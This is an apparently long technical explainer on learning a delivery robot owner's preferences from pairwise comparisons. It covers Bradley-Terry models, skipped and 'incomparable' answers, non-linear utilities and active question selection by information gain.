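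- an answered question: ln[1 − r(w)] + ln P(answer, given not skipped)
- a skipped question: ln r(w)

Now suppose that r depends on the two trajectories but not on the weights:

1. The terms ln[1 − r] and ln r are then the same for every candidate w.
2. Adding the same amount to every candidate does not change which one has the highest likelihood, and it cancels when Bayes' rule rescales the probabilities.
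3. Only the answers remain, so the program can fit the ordinary Bradley-Terry model to them and ignore the skips.

The skip rate can still vary from pair to pair without biasing the weights. For example, an owner who finds long clips tedious might skip 40% of them but only 5% of short ones, which leaves fewer answers about long clips. This assumes that the Bradley-Terry model is right. If it is wrong, the skips change the mix of pairs and therefore which weights fit best.

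The condition fails if the owner's leaning affects whether they skip. Suppose the owner is embarrassed to seem reckless and skips half of the questions where they would have picked A, the faster run. The skip probability is then half of σ(u), which depends on the weights. Among the recorded answers, A's share drops from 27% to 16%, and the estimated gap is −1.69 instead of −1.

Breaking the condition does not always cause bias. If the skip rate depends on the weights but the remaining answers still follow σ(u), dropping the skips loses information but adds no bias. But if the owner skips whenever the two runs look about equal, the remaining answers no longer follow σ(u), and dropping the skips inflates the gap, just as dropping ties does.

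Statisticians call answers "missing completely at random" if every question is equally likely to be skipped, and "missing not at random" if the chance of a skip depends on the unrecorded answer. Dittrich, Francis and colleagues (2012), in *Missing observations in paired comparison data*, consider these the two most common cases for paired comparisons. They combine the Bradley-Terry model for the answers with a second model for which answers are missing. Hatzinger and Maier's *prefmod* software (2025) handles both cases to some extent.

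According to Cattelan, the software could fit such models for at most six items, because it lists every possible pattern of answers, and six items have 32,768 patterns. She adds that telling the two kinds of missing answer apart may require a very large number of observations. A model with only two weights doesn't need this list, but a single owner may produce few skips to learn from.

### What "both too poor" reveals

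Cattelan points out that two people can answer every comparison identically even if one likes every item and the other dislikes them all. Finding the zero point between liking and disliking takes further choice experiments or assumptions. If the owner answers that both runs are too poor, that provides some of the missing information, because it compares each run with a standard the owner has in mind.

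The noisy-perception account of the Bradley-Terry model leads to a formula. With Gumbel errors and β = 1, a run of utility U looks worse than a level L with probability exp(−e^(U − L)). If the two errors are independent, both runs look worse than L with probability

P(both too poor) = exp(−e^(U(A) − L) − e^(U(B) − L))

For utilities of 5 and 6 and a level of 6, this is exp(−0.37 − 1), or 25%.

Suppose the program lowers the speed of both runs by 1, so that they score (2, 1) and (0, 2.5). The score difference is still (2, −1.5), and the owner would still split 27/73 in a forced choice. But the utilities fall to 4 and 5, so the owner calls both runs too poor 60% of the time. Lowering the clearance of both original runs by 0.5 has the same effect. The program can infer from this that half a unit of clearance is worth one unit of speed, although all three questions have the same Δ. When the owner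 can reject both runs, the program can learn even from a question with two copies of the same run, which would be useless in a forced choice.

The skip rate also determines the level L. In the original question, the recorded answers give a gap of −1 between A and B. A skip rate of 25% is then consistent only with B's utility being equal to L. If the program told the owner to press the button when both runs are worse than leaving the robot at home, then leaving it at home is worth as much to the owner as run B.

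Under the Gumbel model, dropping these skips does not bias the weights. In the race between two waiting times that produced the Bradley-Terry formula, the earlier a run finishes, the better it looks. The owner rejects both runs when even the first finish comes late. The time of the first finish is independent of which run finishes first, so the remaining answers still follow σ(u). This would not hold exactly with Thurstone's normal noise.

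Using the skips requires stronger assumptions than dropping them:

- The level has to stay the same. If the owner sees some better runs and the level rises from 6 to 7, the skip rate for A and B goes from 25% to 60%. A program that assumes a fixed level would conclude that it had overestimated both runs.
- The owner has to judge "too poor" by the same weights as "better". An owner who rejects any run in which the robot brushes against someone, however fast it is, follows a different rule.
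- The skip must really mean "too poor", and a plain skip button cannot guarantee that.

### How researchers have treated skips

Christiano and colleagues gave their contractors four keys: one for each clip, one for "tie" and one for "can't tell". The instructions reserved "tie" for clips that looked about the same, and "can't tell" for clips that were confusing or hard to evaluate. The program dropped every "can't tell" pair and counted each tie as half a win for each clip.

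For A and B at the true weights, a half-and-half label pushes the weights by (0.5 − 0.27) × (2, −1.5), or about (0.46, −0.35), while a dropped pair does not push them at all. A contractor who mixes up the two keys therefore changes the estimate.

The instructions for one task show how a skip can depend on the behaviour in the clip. The agent had to balance a pendulum, and the researchers warned of many ties where the pendulum had fallen and many "can't tells" where it was off the screen. They dropped pairs with both pendulums out of view, so the program could not learn from those pairs how bad it was to leave the screen. The researchers partly made up for this by telling contractors to prefer a visible pendulum that had not fallen to one they could not see.

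For Atari games, the researchers asked contractors to avoid "can't tell" unless they were truly confused, and to treat a clip as average play if it began after the agent had died. Such rules produce more answers, but some of them will be guesses. The model partly accounts for these guesses by allowing for 10% random answers. The paper does not report how often contractors pressed "can't tell".

Other work has also grouped different kinds of skip together. Drago and colleagues distinguish incomparability caused by a real conflict between objectives from incomparability caused by poor data, an ambiguous question or an inconsistent person. They note that practical methods discard both without separating them. Abdelkareem and colleagues describe the low-reward pairs that B-Pref's Skip teacher skips as incomparable, though the teacher could rank them.

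### A model of "I don't know"

Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, modelled when a person would skip, but for a different question. Their program learned driving preferences over seven features, such as speed and distance to other cars. After each comparison, it asked which feature was most responsible for the preference. In the notation used here, the probability that the person names objective i is

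P(i) = exp(βwᵢ|Δᵢ|) / Σⱼ exp(βwⱼ|Δⱼ|)

where |Δᵢ| is the size of the score difference on that objective, and the sum runs over all d objectives. The person says "I don't know" when these probabilities are nearly equal:

P("I don't know") = 1 if every P(i) is within ε of 1/d, and 0 otherwise

For A and B with β = 1, speed contributes 1 × 2 = 2 and clearance contributes 2 × 1.5 = 3, so the owner names clearance 73% of the time and speed 27%. Basu and colleagues estimated ε at 0.066 in a pilot study. At that value, an owner with two objectives skips the question only if both probabilities lie between 43% and 57%, so this owner would answer.

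An owner with weights (1, 1.33) would answer "I don't know" to the feature question, because both contributions are 2. That owner would also be indifferent between A and B, but an owner can skip the feature question and still prefer one run. If one run were better by 2 on speed and by 1.5 on clearance, the contributions would again be equal and the owner would again skip the question. The utility gap would be 4, however, so the owner would choose the better run 98% of the time.

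After an "I don't know" to the feature question, the program updated only from the answer to the comparison. The skip formula affected only which question it asked next. The program predicted how likely a skip was and chose the question it expected to rule out the most candidate weights, counting a skipped feature question as less informative.

Basu and colleagues tested this on simulated drivers who made mistakes. The table gives the results after 40 questions for one set of true weights. "Close" weights are those whose dot product with the true weights is above 0.9.

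| Condition | Probability of the true weights | Probability of close weights |
|---|---|---|
| Must answer the feature question | 0.012 | 0.6 |
| May say "I don't know" | 0.016 | 0.8 (0.9 elsewhere in the paper) |
| May say "I don't know", and the program plans for it | 0.003 | 0.23 |

Allowing skips helped, but when the program also planned for them, its performance fell to about what it was with no feature questions. This surprised the researchers because the program's model of the skips was correct. They suspect that the model interacts badly with their method of choosing questions, which is based only on how many candidates an answer would rule out.

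The program never used skips as evidence, so the result does not show that they are useless for that purpose. Under the paper's formula, a skipped feature question about A and B would rule out all positive weights for which the two contributions differ by more than 0.27. In a later study, ten people trained a simulated car and could skip questions. They preferred the car trained with feature questions to the one trained with comparisons alone in 74% of tests, but the paper does not report how often they skipped.

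### Which buttons to offer

There seems to be no study from 2025 or 2026 that measures how often real annotators skip comparisons or press "can't tell", so an engineer has little basis for assuming a skip rate. Many datasets don't record the answers needed to estimate one. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) notes that datasets of human preferences rarely allow even "indifferent" as an answer, because it seems to convey nothing useful. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) gave annotators a separate "tie" button for comparing language models' responses, but put "both bad" and "cannot judge" under a single label, so a count of that label would not show how often annotators were unable to judge.

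For the delivery robot, adding "about equal", "both bad" and "cannot judge" buttons beside "A" and "B" would separate most of the cases. The program can fit "about equal" with a tie model. It can use "both bad" to estimate the owner's level, or drop it if the owner's standards seem to drift. It should leave "cannot judge" out of the fit but record it with both runs' scores, the clips' length and the time of the question.

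An owner may still choose "Cannot judge" either because they are distracted or because they are torn between speed and clearance. Asking the same question on another day helps to distinguish the two. An owner who skips 10% of questions through distraction will usually answer the second time, while one who cannot make the tradeoff will probably skip it again.

The program can also compare skip rates across pairs. Distraction should affect all pairs of similar length about equally, but an owner who struggles with tradeoffs should skip A against B more often than D against B, where D is at least as good on both objectives. If the owner skips 25 of 100 questions with a tradeoff and 10 of 100 without one, the difference is about 2.8 standard errors, which is unlikely to be due to chance. With only 20 questions of each kind, the same difference in rates could easily be due to chance.

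The program should check whether skip rates vary with Δ and also compare them between high-scoring and low-scoring pairs. Checking Δ alone would miss an owner who skips poor runs instead of using the "both bad" button. In the earlier example, the pairs had the same Δ but skip rates of 25% and 60%.

The skip rate can vary with the scores even if skips don't depend on the weights, because some differences are harder to see. One owner's data can't show whether skips depend on the weights, because that owner's weights never change. If several owners judge the same recordings, the program can check whether owners with different weights skip different pairs. Differences that are hard to see should cause skips for all of them, but which runs seem equal or too poor will vary with each owner's tastes.

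## What if people do not weigh objectives by a fixed sum?

### The balanced run

An owner can answer every question carefully and still give answers that no set of weights fits. Suppose the robot can choose a fast run that scores (10, 0), a careful run that scores (0, 10) or a balanced run that scores (4, 4). The owner prefers the balanced run to both others because a robot that neglects either objective is useless to them.

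No non-negative weights w₁ for speed and w₂ for clearance allow this:

1. Preferring the balanced run to the fast one requires 4w₁ + 4w₂ > 10w₁.
2. Preferring it to the careful one requires 4w₁ + 4w₂ > 10w₂.
3. Adding the two gives 8(w₁ + w₂) > 10(w₁ + w₂), which is true only if w₁ + w₂ is negative.

The balanced run loses because it lies below the straight line between the other two. The midpoint of that line is (5, 5), which beats (4, 4) on both objectives. A balanced run that scored (6, 6) would win with weights (1, 1), which give it 12 against 10 for the others. A robot that alternated between the fast and careful runs would average (5, 5), which is better than always driving the balanced run under any positive weights, but an owner who wants every delivery to be acceptable would still prefer the balanced run.

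Suppose the owner picks the balanced run 90 times out of 100 against each of the others, and the program allows only non-negative weights. The best-fitting weights are then (0, 0). The gradient there is 40 × (−6, 4) + 40 × (4, −6) = (−80, −80), so the likelihood could rise only if a weight became negative. With zero weights, the model predicts an even split on every question, as if the owner's strong and steady preference were noise. If the program fixes the length of the weights and estimates β instead, the estimate is 0.

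Without the restriction, the weights (−1.1, −1.1) match both tallies exactly. The owner then appears to dislike both speed and clearance, and a planner using these weights would drive the robot slowly and close to pedestrians.

Sometimes a small change to the model is enough. If each extra unit of an objective is worth less than the one before, the owner's utility might be √speed + √clearance, which gives the balanced run 4 and the others 3.16. An engineer who suspects this can replace the scores with their square roots and keep logistic regression unchanged.

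### Minimum requirements and strict priorities

Another owner has weights of (1, 2) but refuses any run in which the robot comes closer than one metre to a pedestrian. Here the clearance score is the robot's smallest distance from a pedestrian, in metres. A run that scores (5, 0.9) has a weighted sum of 6.8 and run B has a sum of 6, but this owner chooses B.

The weights alone can enforce the rule only if a tenth of a metre of clearance outweighs any gain in speed. If speeds differ by up to 5 units, the clearance weight must be more than 50 times the speed weight. The robot would then give up all its speed to pass someone at 3.1 metres instead of 3, which the owner never asked for. If the engineer instead adds an objective that equals 1 whenever a run breaks the rule, its weight diverges to minus infinity, because the owner rejects every such run and the answers are therefore separated. It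 is simpler to have the planner discard the forbidden runs and apply the weights to the rest.

An owner with a strict priority order compares clearance first and uses speed only to break ties. If the program records clearance to the nearest tenth and speeds differ by at most 5, any ratio of clearance weight to speed weight above 50 reproduces this order. If clearance is continuous, no utility function of any kind can reproduce it. At each clearance, the utilities of a slow run and a fast run would be the endpoints of an interval, and the intervals for different clearances could not overlap. Each interval would therefore contain a different rational number, which is impossible because there are more possible clearances than rational numbers.

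Real priority rules are usually looser, which can make them circular. Suppose the owner ignores differences in clearance below 0.5 and then goes by speed. Among runs with (speed, clearance) scores of (3, 1), (2, 1.4) and (1, 1.8), the first beats the second on speed, the second beats the third on speed, and the third beats the first on clearance. The earlier cycle test would detect this, because the cycle always runs in the same direction.

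### How to detect the misfit

The cycle test does not catch the owner who likes balance, because that owner's answers follow a consistent utility that is not a weighted sum. Other checks do, and their warning signs include a negative weight on an objective that everyone wants, a β near zero, and an owner who repeats answers more often than the fitted weights predict (here, 82% of the time instead of 50%).

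A more direct check uses two pairs with the same score difference at different levels. Under a weighted sum, both pairs must split the same way. Suppose the owner's utility is the sum of the square roots, with β = 1:

- (10, 0) against (8, 2) has Δ = (2, −2), and the owner picks the first run 25% of the time.
- (2, 8) against (0, 10) also has Δ = (2, −2), and the owner picks the first run 75% of the time.

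With 100 answers to each question, the difference is about eight standard errors, so even a much milder curve would be detectable. The program can also fit a more flexible model and compare it with the weighted sum on answers not used to fit either one. The comparison needs separate answers because a model that contains the weighted sum as a special case will always fit the original answers at least as well.

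### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process models utility without a formula. It gives every list of scores an expected utility and an uncertainty, and assumes that runs with similar scores have similar utilities. When the owner prefers one run to another, the program raises its estimate for the first run and for runs with similar scores, and lowers its estimate for the second. Because no formula fixes its shape, the utility can peak in the middle of a score's range or rise in steps.

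*Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* tested this on a robot that played mini-golf. Ten people each gave eight targets scores from 2 to 9, and the robot had to learn from comparisons which shots they liked. The only features were the shot's speed and angle. Under a weighted sum, the best shot always lies near a corner of the robot's range, so a target in the middle can never be ranked best. Each person answered 15 questions per method, plus five random ones for testing, and rated each method's best shot from 1 to 9.

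| Method | Test answers predicted | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, selected questions | 74% | 6.9 |
| Gaussian process, random questions | 62% | 5.1 |
| Weighted sum, selected questions | 62% | 3.4 |

With random questions, the flexible model predicted answers no better than the weighted sum, so much of its advantage depended on choosing good questions. The task also suited the flexible model unusually well because it involved an angle, which nobody wants to be as large as possible, whereas most owners do want more clearance.

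When the true reward is a weighted sum, the more flexible Gaussian process needs more answers to learn it. In the paper's simulations of driving and tossing, the weighted-sum model learned faster in this case, although the Gaussian process eventually caught up. Its calculations also become heavy when there are many features.

Zintgraf and colleagues reduce the number of questions needed by assuming that more of each objective is better. Their program starts from an equally weighted sum and adds imaginary comparisons with a run that is best, or worst, on every objective. In simulations with five objectives, starting from the weighted sum improved results at first but later made them worse than starting without it. They therefore dropped the sum after five questions and kept the imaginary comparisons.

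They then tried the method on traffic control in Amsterdam. A simulator produced results for 256 signal settings in one of the city's busiest areas over two hours of rush-hour traffic. Eleven objectives measured delays and queues for different directions and kinds of traffic. The researchers removed every setting that another one beat, which left 75, and two experts from the city searched these for the one they liked best.

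| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise questions before stopping | 22 | 20 |
| Ranking questions before stopping | 8 | 12 |
| Time, pairwise | 4:06 | 2:37 |
| Time, ranking | 1:43 | 6:14 |

The two experts ended with the same setting when they ranked a growing list, but with different settings when they compared pairs. This suggests that at least one pairwise search ended before finding that expert's favourite, though two people are too few to settle the question and their true utilities are unknown. Both experts felt satisfied after twenty answers, despite the eleven objectives. But they needed only one good setting out of 75, and a planner that scores new runs needs a much more complete estimate of the utility function.

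### Pairs that nobody can rank

A Gaussian process still assumes that every run has a single utility, and therefore that the owner can rank any two runs. Economists call the assumption that a person can rank any two options the completeness axiom. Under it, the person either prefers one option or finds them equally good. Together with transitivity, the axiom puts all options in one order, possibly with ties.

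John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who made the completeness axiom part of modern utility theory in the 1940s, had doubts about it themselves, and in 1962 Robert Aumann developed a utility theory without it. According to Drago and colleagues, Aumann argued that a person who cannot decide between two options is not being irrational, and that forcing them to decide violates their rationality. This makes completeness different from transitivity. If an owner prefers B to A, D to B and A to D, no ranking can satisfy all three judgements. If the owner instead declines to rank A and B, there is no judgement about that pair to conflict with the others.

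A small improvement can show whether an owner finds two runs equally good or incomparable. If A and B are equally good, making A slightly faster should make it the better run. If the owner is instead torn between speed and clearance, they will still be torn after the change.

Without completeness, a set of utility functions can replace a single one, and one option is better than another only if every function in the set gives it a higher value. Suppose the owner considers any ratio of clearance weight to speed weight between 1 and 3 reasonable. D is better than B at every such ratio, because it is as fast and keeps farther away. A is better than B at ratios below 1.33 and worse above, so this owner cannot rank A and B.

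Drago and colleagues cite psychological evidence for this view. Tversky and Shafir found in 1992 that people postpone decisions more often when the options conflict. Costa-Gomes and colleagues found in 2022 that people who could postpone chose more consistently than people who had to choose. They also found that a model with incomplete preferences explained their subjects' behaviour better than standard rational choice did. The gain in consistency is weaker evidence than it looks, because people with complete but noisy preferences would also seem more consistent if they could avoid the hardest questions.

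### A Bradley-Terry model with four answers

Drago and colleagues let the person give one of four answers: the first run is better, the second is better, they are equal, or they are incomparable. Each run has a separate utility for every objective, so a pair of runs has a list of gaps, g, instead of a single gap. For A and B with the weights (1, 2), the gaps are 2 for speed and −3 for clearance, which add up to the usual total of −1.

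They require any model of these answers to behave sensibly in extreme cases:

- If the first run is far better on every objective, "first better" must be the most probable answer, and likewise for the second.
- If all the gaps shrink to zero, it must be "equal".
- If the gaps grow equally large but in opposite directions, it must be "incomparable".

Their own model, the multi-objective Bradley-Terry model, gives each answer a strength and divides it by the total of all four:

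- first better: exp(S/2), where S is the sum of the gaps
- second better: exp(−S/2)
- equal: exp(a)
- incomparable: exp(c × spread + b)

The spread is √Σ(gᵢ − ḡ)², where ḡ is the average gap. It is zero when all objectives favour the same run by the same amount. The constants a and b set how readily the person answers "equal" and "incomparable", and c sets how strongly conflict counts.

The paper's experiment uses a = 1, b = 0 and c = 1/2. With these values, for gaps of (3, 3), the sum is 6 and the spread is 0, so the strengths are e³ = 20.09, e⁻³ = 0.05, e¹ = 2.72 and e⁰ = 1. For gaps of (3, −3), the sum is 0 and the spread is √18 = 4.24, so the strengths are 1, 1, 2.72 and e^2.12 = 8.34.

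| Gaps | First better | Second better | Equal | Incomparable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 84.2% | 0.2% | 11.4% | 4.2% |
| (3, −3) | 7.7% | 7.7% | 20.8% | 63.9% |
| (0, 0) | 17.5% | 17.5% | 47.5% | 17.5% |
| (2, −3), A against B | 5.6% | 15.2% | 25.1% | 54.1% |

The ordinary Bradley-Terry model gives an even split for both (3, −3) and (0, 0), because it depends only on the sum. With a single objective and no "incomparable" answer, the new formula reduces to Davidson's model for ties.

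The spread is an imperfect measure of conflict because it also grows when the objectives agree on the winner but not on the margin. For gaps of (6, 0), the first run is better on one objective and no worse on the other, yet the model gives "incomparable" a 27% chance. A small enough c keeps "first better" the most likely answer in such cases, but with four or more objectives, no value of c can do this and also meet the original requirements.

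### Why the loss cannot be convex

In the ordinary fit, each answer's loss is convex, so the log-likelihood is concave and has no false peaks. Drago and colleagues prove that with two or more objectives, no model that meets their requirements has a convex loss for all four answers.

The proof follows the gaps (x, −x) as x goes from very negative to very positive. It uses the fact that a convex curve that levels off at a finite height at one end cannot rise toward that end, so a convex curve that levels off at both ends is flat. Suppose all four losses were convex.

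1. "Incomparable" must be the most probable of the four answers at both ends, so its probability there is above 1/4 and its loss is finite. Its loss is therefore flat, and its probability is the same number p along the whole line.
2. At x = 0, "equal" must be more probable than p. The two probabilities add up to at most 1, so p is below 1/2.
3. "Equal" must fade to zero at both ends. If it approached a positive value at one end, its loss would level off there and could not rise on the way, so it would be at least as probable at that end as in the middle. But it is above p in the middle and below p at the end.
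4. At each end, "first better" and "second better" therefore share the remaining 1 − p, which is more than 1/2. Neither can reach p, so both stay above zero, and by the same fact both are flat.
5. Three of the probabilities are now constant, so "equal" is constant too. Since it fades to zero at the ends, it is zero everywhere, which contradicts step 2.

In practice, a program that fits such a model can get stuck on a set of utilities that is not the best one.

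### What the four-answer model can deliver

If the program finds the best fit, the divergence between the true and learned answer probabilities shrinks at least as fast as 1/√N for N answers, up to logarithmic factors. If it stops at a worse fit, the guarantee has an extra term, proportional to the share of "incomparable" answers, that does not shrink with more data. For two objectives, Drago and colleagues give a procedure that avoids stopping at a worse fit by solving a limited number of convex problems. Finding an efficient procedure for three objectives is still an open problem.

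The answers always determine the sum of the objectives' utilities. What else they determine depends on the number of objectives:

- With two, they also determine each objective separately, up to swapping the labels, once the engineer has fixed c. The answers cannot reveal c itself, and a wrong value stretches or shrinks the differences between the objectives.
- With three or more, infinitely many different sets of objectives give the same answer probabilities.

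This needs more varied questions than an ordinary fit. With k features, the pairs must include at least k(k + 1)/2 different score differences instead of k. That is 3 instead of 2 for the delivery robot, and 325 instead of 25 for a task with 25 features.

Drago and colleagues illustrated the theory on a grid of 25 cells with a simulated expert who followed their formula. The agent had to reach a target and stay in the top row, but it could not be in both places at once. The researchers gave the program the expert's true c, and from 5,000 answers it recovered both objectives well. When they added a third objective, keeping away from obstacles, part of its penalty appeared in the program's estimates of the other two, as the theory predicts.

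Bianconi (2025), in *Multi-Dimensional Reward Learning from Preference Feedback*, a master's thesis on the same problem, tested how much data such models need. He used a similar grid with three objectives and measured how well one of his models predicted the expert's answers, where 1 is perfect. It scored 0.31 after 500 comparisons, 0.68 after 5,000 and 0.90 after nearly 45,000. The program had to learn a value for every cell on every objective, so an owner with two known objectives would need far fewer comparisons, but still more than for a weighted sum. Bianconi also tried a model with a convex loss, but it met only some of the requirements and learned the same values for every objective. He knew of no public dataset in which people could answer "incomparable", so whether anybody answers according to these formulas remains untested.

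### The case for keeping the weights

Even if an owner cannot rank A and B, the robot will still drive like one of them or like something in between, and someone has to choose that tradeoff. On this view, if the owner answers "incomparable", the engineer just has to make the choice instead, whereas a forced choice at least comes from the owner.

That argument shows that every choice implies some tradeoff, but not that all of an owner's choices imply the same one. Suppose the owner cannot rank A against B or B against C, and picks at random when forced to choose. Only weights of (0, 0) fit the two even splits, just as if the owner had considered both pairs tied. The owner then appears to choose carelessly, even though they would pick D over B every time.

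The stronger defence of the weighted sum is that its fitted weights may predict well enough. Most smooth utilities are nearly linear over a small range. If utility is √speed + √clearance, the runs (3, 5) and (4, 4) differ by only 0.03, and a sum with equal weights scores them the same. The weighted sum fails on the balanced run because the other runs lie at the far ends of both scales, so the problem would never arise for a robot whose possible runs all score between 3 and 5. In the golf study, where the range was wide, the weighted sum predicted 62% of answers, compared with 50% for guessing.

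Even the four-answer model partly supports using weights. Its odds of "first better" to "second better" are e^S, as in the ordinary Bradley-Terry model, so dropping the other two answers does not bias the estimated sum. Bianconi saw this in practice when an ordinary fit that ignored the incomparable pairs learned roughly the average of the objectives.

Suppose, then, that the owner with weights (1, 2) answers about A and B many times according to the four-answer model. The three approaches would draw different conclusions from the same tallies:

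| Approach | Inference from 6% "A", 15% "B", 25% "equal", 54% "incomparable" | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, winners only | B is better by about 1 | Drives B |
| Gaussian process, winners only | B is somewhat better, and similar runs probably are too | Drives B |
| Four-answer model | B is better by about 1 in total, but the objectives disagree by about 5 | Offers the owner both |

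None of this explains a firm preference for the balanced run. When the owner compares it with the fast run, the four-answer model with equal weights of 1 and the same constants gives "incomparable" a probability of 86%, "fast" 7% and "balanced" only 1%. An owner who firmly picks the balanced run values the first few units of each objective more than the later ones, and the program can learn that only if it allows a curved utility function.

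## Which pairs should be shown, and how many answers are needed?

The owner of a delivery robot will not answer hundreds of questions, so the program should ask the most informative ones. Random pairs often waste answers, because one run is better under almost any plausible weights or the answer repeats what earlier ones showed. A program can avoid this by keeping a posterior over the candidate weights, scoring each possible pair, and showing the one with the highest score. After each answer, it updates the posterior and scores the pairs again. This is called active learning, and the methods differ mainly in how they score a pair.

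### Removing as many weights as possible

Sadigh and colleagues score a pair by volume removal. The candidate weights start with a total volume of 1, and an answer multiplies each candidate's share by the probability of that answer under those weights. The volume removed is the amount by which the total falls below 1 before Bayes' rule rescales it. The program picks the pair with the largest expected removal. In driving simulations, this learned the weights faster than methods that did not choose their questions actively.

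In 2019, Bıyık and colleagues showed that this measure has a flaw. With forced choices, two identical trajectories are an optimal question. The argument is short:

1. Let p be the probability of the answer "A", averaged over all the candidates. If the owner answers "A", a share p of the volume survives and 1 − p disappears. If the owner answers "B", p disappears.
2. The expected loss is therefore p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p), which is never more than 1/2 and equals 1/2 when p = 1/2.
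3. If both runs are the same, every candidate gives each answer a probability of 1/2. So p = 1/2, and no other question can score higher.

When the owner compares two copies of the same trajectory, either answer halves every candidate's share, and rescaling then restores the original shares. The answer removes half of the volume but gives no information about which candidate is right. For the five equally likely candidates from the Bayesian example, the question about A and B removes an expected 0.47 of the volume, so volume removal would select a question about two copies of A instead.

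Volume removal worked in earlier studies because optimisers usually fail to find the pair with the highest score. The score has many local peaks, and an optimiser tends to stop at one of them, where the pair is often more useful than the highest-scoring one.

With an "about equal" button, there are three possible answers, and the largest expected loss is 2/3, which occurs only when each answer has an average probability of 1/3. Under the Rao-Kupper tie model with a threshold of 1, the owner calls two identical runs equal 46% of the time and picks each copy 27% of the time, so the expected loss is 0.64. The question about B and C has an expected loss of 0.66, which makes it a better choice than the identical pair.

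This fix is fragile. With a threshold of 1, the identical pair still scores higher than A against B, which scores 0.62. With a threshold of 0.69, the model gives each of the three answers a probability of 1/3 for identical runs, so the useless question is optimal again.

### Asking what the owner can answer

Bıyık and colleagues replaced volume removal with information gain, which measures how much an answer is expected to reduce the program's uncertainty about the weights. It equals the difference between two quantities:

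information gain = program's uncertainty about the answer − owner's own expected uncertainty

The first quantity is high when the program cannot predict the answer. The second is averaged over the candidate weights and is high when even an owner with known weights could easily give either answer. Both use Shannon entropy, which for two answers with probabilities p and 1 − p is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). An even split has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain answer has an entropy of 0.

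Suppose (1, 2) and (2, 1) are the only candidates and each has a probability of 50%. The program can ask one of two questions:

- **Two copies of run A.** The owner's answer is a coin flip under either candidate. The program's uncertainty is 1 bit, the owner's is also 1 bit, and the gain is 0.
- **Two runs with Δ = (4, −4).** The utility gap is −4 under (1, 2) and 4 under (2, 1). The owner picks the first run 2% of the time in one case and 98% in the other. The program's uncertainty is again 1 bit, because the two cases average out to 50%. But the owner's is only 0.13 bits, so the gain is 0.87.

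Volume removal gives both questions the top score of 1/2 because it uses only the average probability. Information gain also accounts for how confident each candidate's answer would be. The next table applies both measures to the five candidates, with β = 1 and forced choices.

| Question | Volume removed | Program's uncertainty | Owner's expected uncertainty | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
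| Two copies of A | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| B or C | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| A or B | 0.47 | 0.96 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| E or F | 0.44 | 0.91 | 0.68 | 0.23 |

Comparing A with B has the highest gain, although the program can predict the owner's answer slightly better than it can for B and C. Under three of the five candidate sets of weights, the owner would be more than 90% sure which of A and B to choose, but only two would make the owner that sure between B and C. Fisher information instead rates a question at one assumed set of weights, so the program has to guess the weights before it has learned them.

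Information gain takes about as much computation as volume removal, because both need only the predicted probabilities for each candidate pair. In their simulations, Bıyık and colleagues generated 500,000 possible pairs from random actions and searched through them for every question.

The program picks the best next question without planning further ahead. The paper guarantees that this method gains at least a share 1 − ε of the information from the best sequence of questions if it asks ln(1/ε) times as many. Reaching 95% would therefore take at most about three times as many questions as the best sequence. The guarantee assumes a finite set of possible questions and ignores sampling error.

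The method also relies on β, the assumed consistency of the owner's choices. If β is set very high, the model predicts almost no uncertainty in the owner's answer for any two runs that differ at all, so the program may again ask about two runs that nobody could tell apart. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is only as good as its model of the person.

### When to stop

Each question takes the owner's time, so the program should stop asking when another answer isn't worth that time. Bıyık and colleagues subtract a penalty for asking from each question's information gain, and stop when the result is negative for every remaining question.

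Suppose the program can ask only the three questions about the robot's runs, and it stops when none of them is expected to give more than 0.3 bits of information. It first asks about A and B, which is expected to give 0.48 bits. If the owner answers "B", the best next question is about A and B again, but that is now expected to give only 0.27 bits, so the program stops. With a threshold of 0.2 bits, it would continue.

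The proof uses the fact that the information in different answers overlaps, so a list of questions can't provide more information than the sum of what each would provide if the program asked it now. If every question's cost exceeds the value of the information it would provide now, the total cost of any list also exceeds the value of the information the list would provide.

This argument covers lists fixed in advance. A program that adapts to each answer can sometimes gain by continuing after the rule would stop. Suppose the first question provides 0.53 bits, and its answer shows which of two follow-up questions to ask. The right follow-up then provides 0.9 bits, though either would provide only 0.5 if asked first. If each question needs to provide 0.6 bits to justify asking it, the rule stops immediately, but the first question and the right follow-up would together provide 1.43 bits, more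 than the 1.2 needed to justify asking two questions.

It is also hard to say how many bits a minute of the owner's time is worth. In the paper's tests, the researchers used 100 simulated users to choose a value that would make the program stop when the learned weights were barely improving. They then tested the rule on 100 other simulated users, and it stopped close to the best point in all four tasks.

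The cost can vary between questions. Those tests used a lower cost for pairs that differ mainly on one objective, since they may be easier to interpret. For example, the cost would be 1.5 lower for two equally fast runs that differ by 2 units of clearance than for A against B, which differ by 2 on speed and 1.5 on clearance.

### Did people find the questions easier?

Bıyık and colleagues first compared the two measures on simulated users. Learning the weights was faster with information gain in all four tasks, with and without the "about equal" button. The simulated users also made fewer mistakes with information gain than with volume removal, but only slightly fewer than with random questions.

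In their user study, 15 people took part in the driving and tossing simulations, and 12 watched a physical one-armed robot called Fetch. Participants first ranked the features, which was meant to make their answers more consistent. They then answered 30 forced-choice questions, 15 selected by each method and mixed in random order, without knowing which method had selected each one.

After every question, participants rated from 1 to 7 how easy it was to choose. They found the information-gain questions easier in all three settings (p < 0.005). With these questions, they also said less often that they could not tell the two options apart, and this difference was significant in the driving and tossing simulations.

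At the end of each simulation, participants watched two trajectories, each planned with the weights from one method. On another seven-point scale, they significantly preferred the one from the information gain method in both simulations (p < 0.05). The Fetch group skipped this step because planning the best arm movement would have taken too much computation.

The study gives good evidence that information gain is better than volume removal after 15 answers. It gives less evidence about whether 15 answers are enough, because participants compared the two methods only with each other, and the trajectory they preferred could still be far from what they wanted.

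### How many answers later studies needed

Counting bits gives a rough lower limit on the number of answers. Identifying one of 1,000 equally likely candidates takes about 10 bits, and a forced choice provides at most 1, so the program needs at least about 10 answers. If a typical answer provides between a quarter and half a bit, like those in the table, the program needs 20 to 40.

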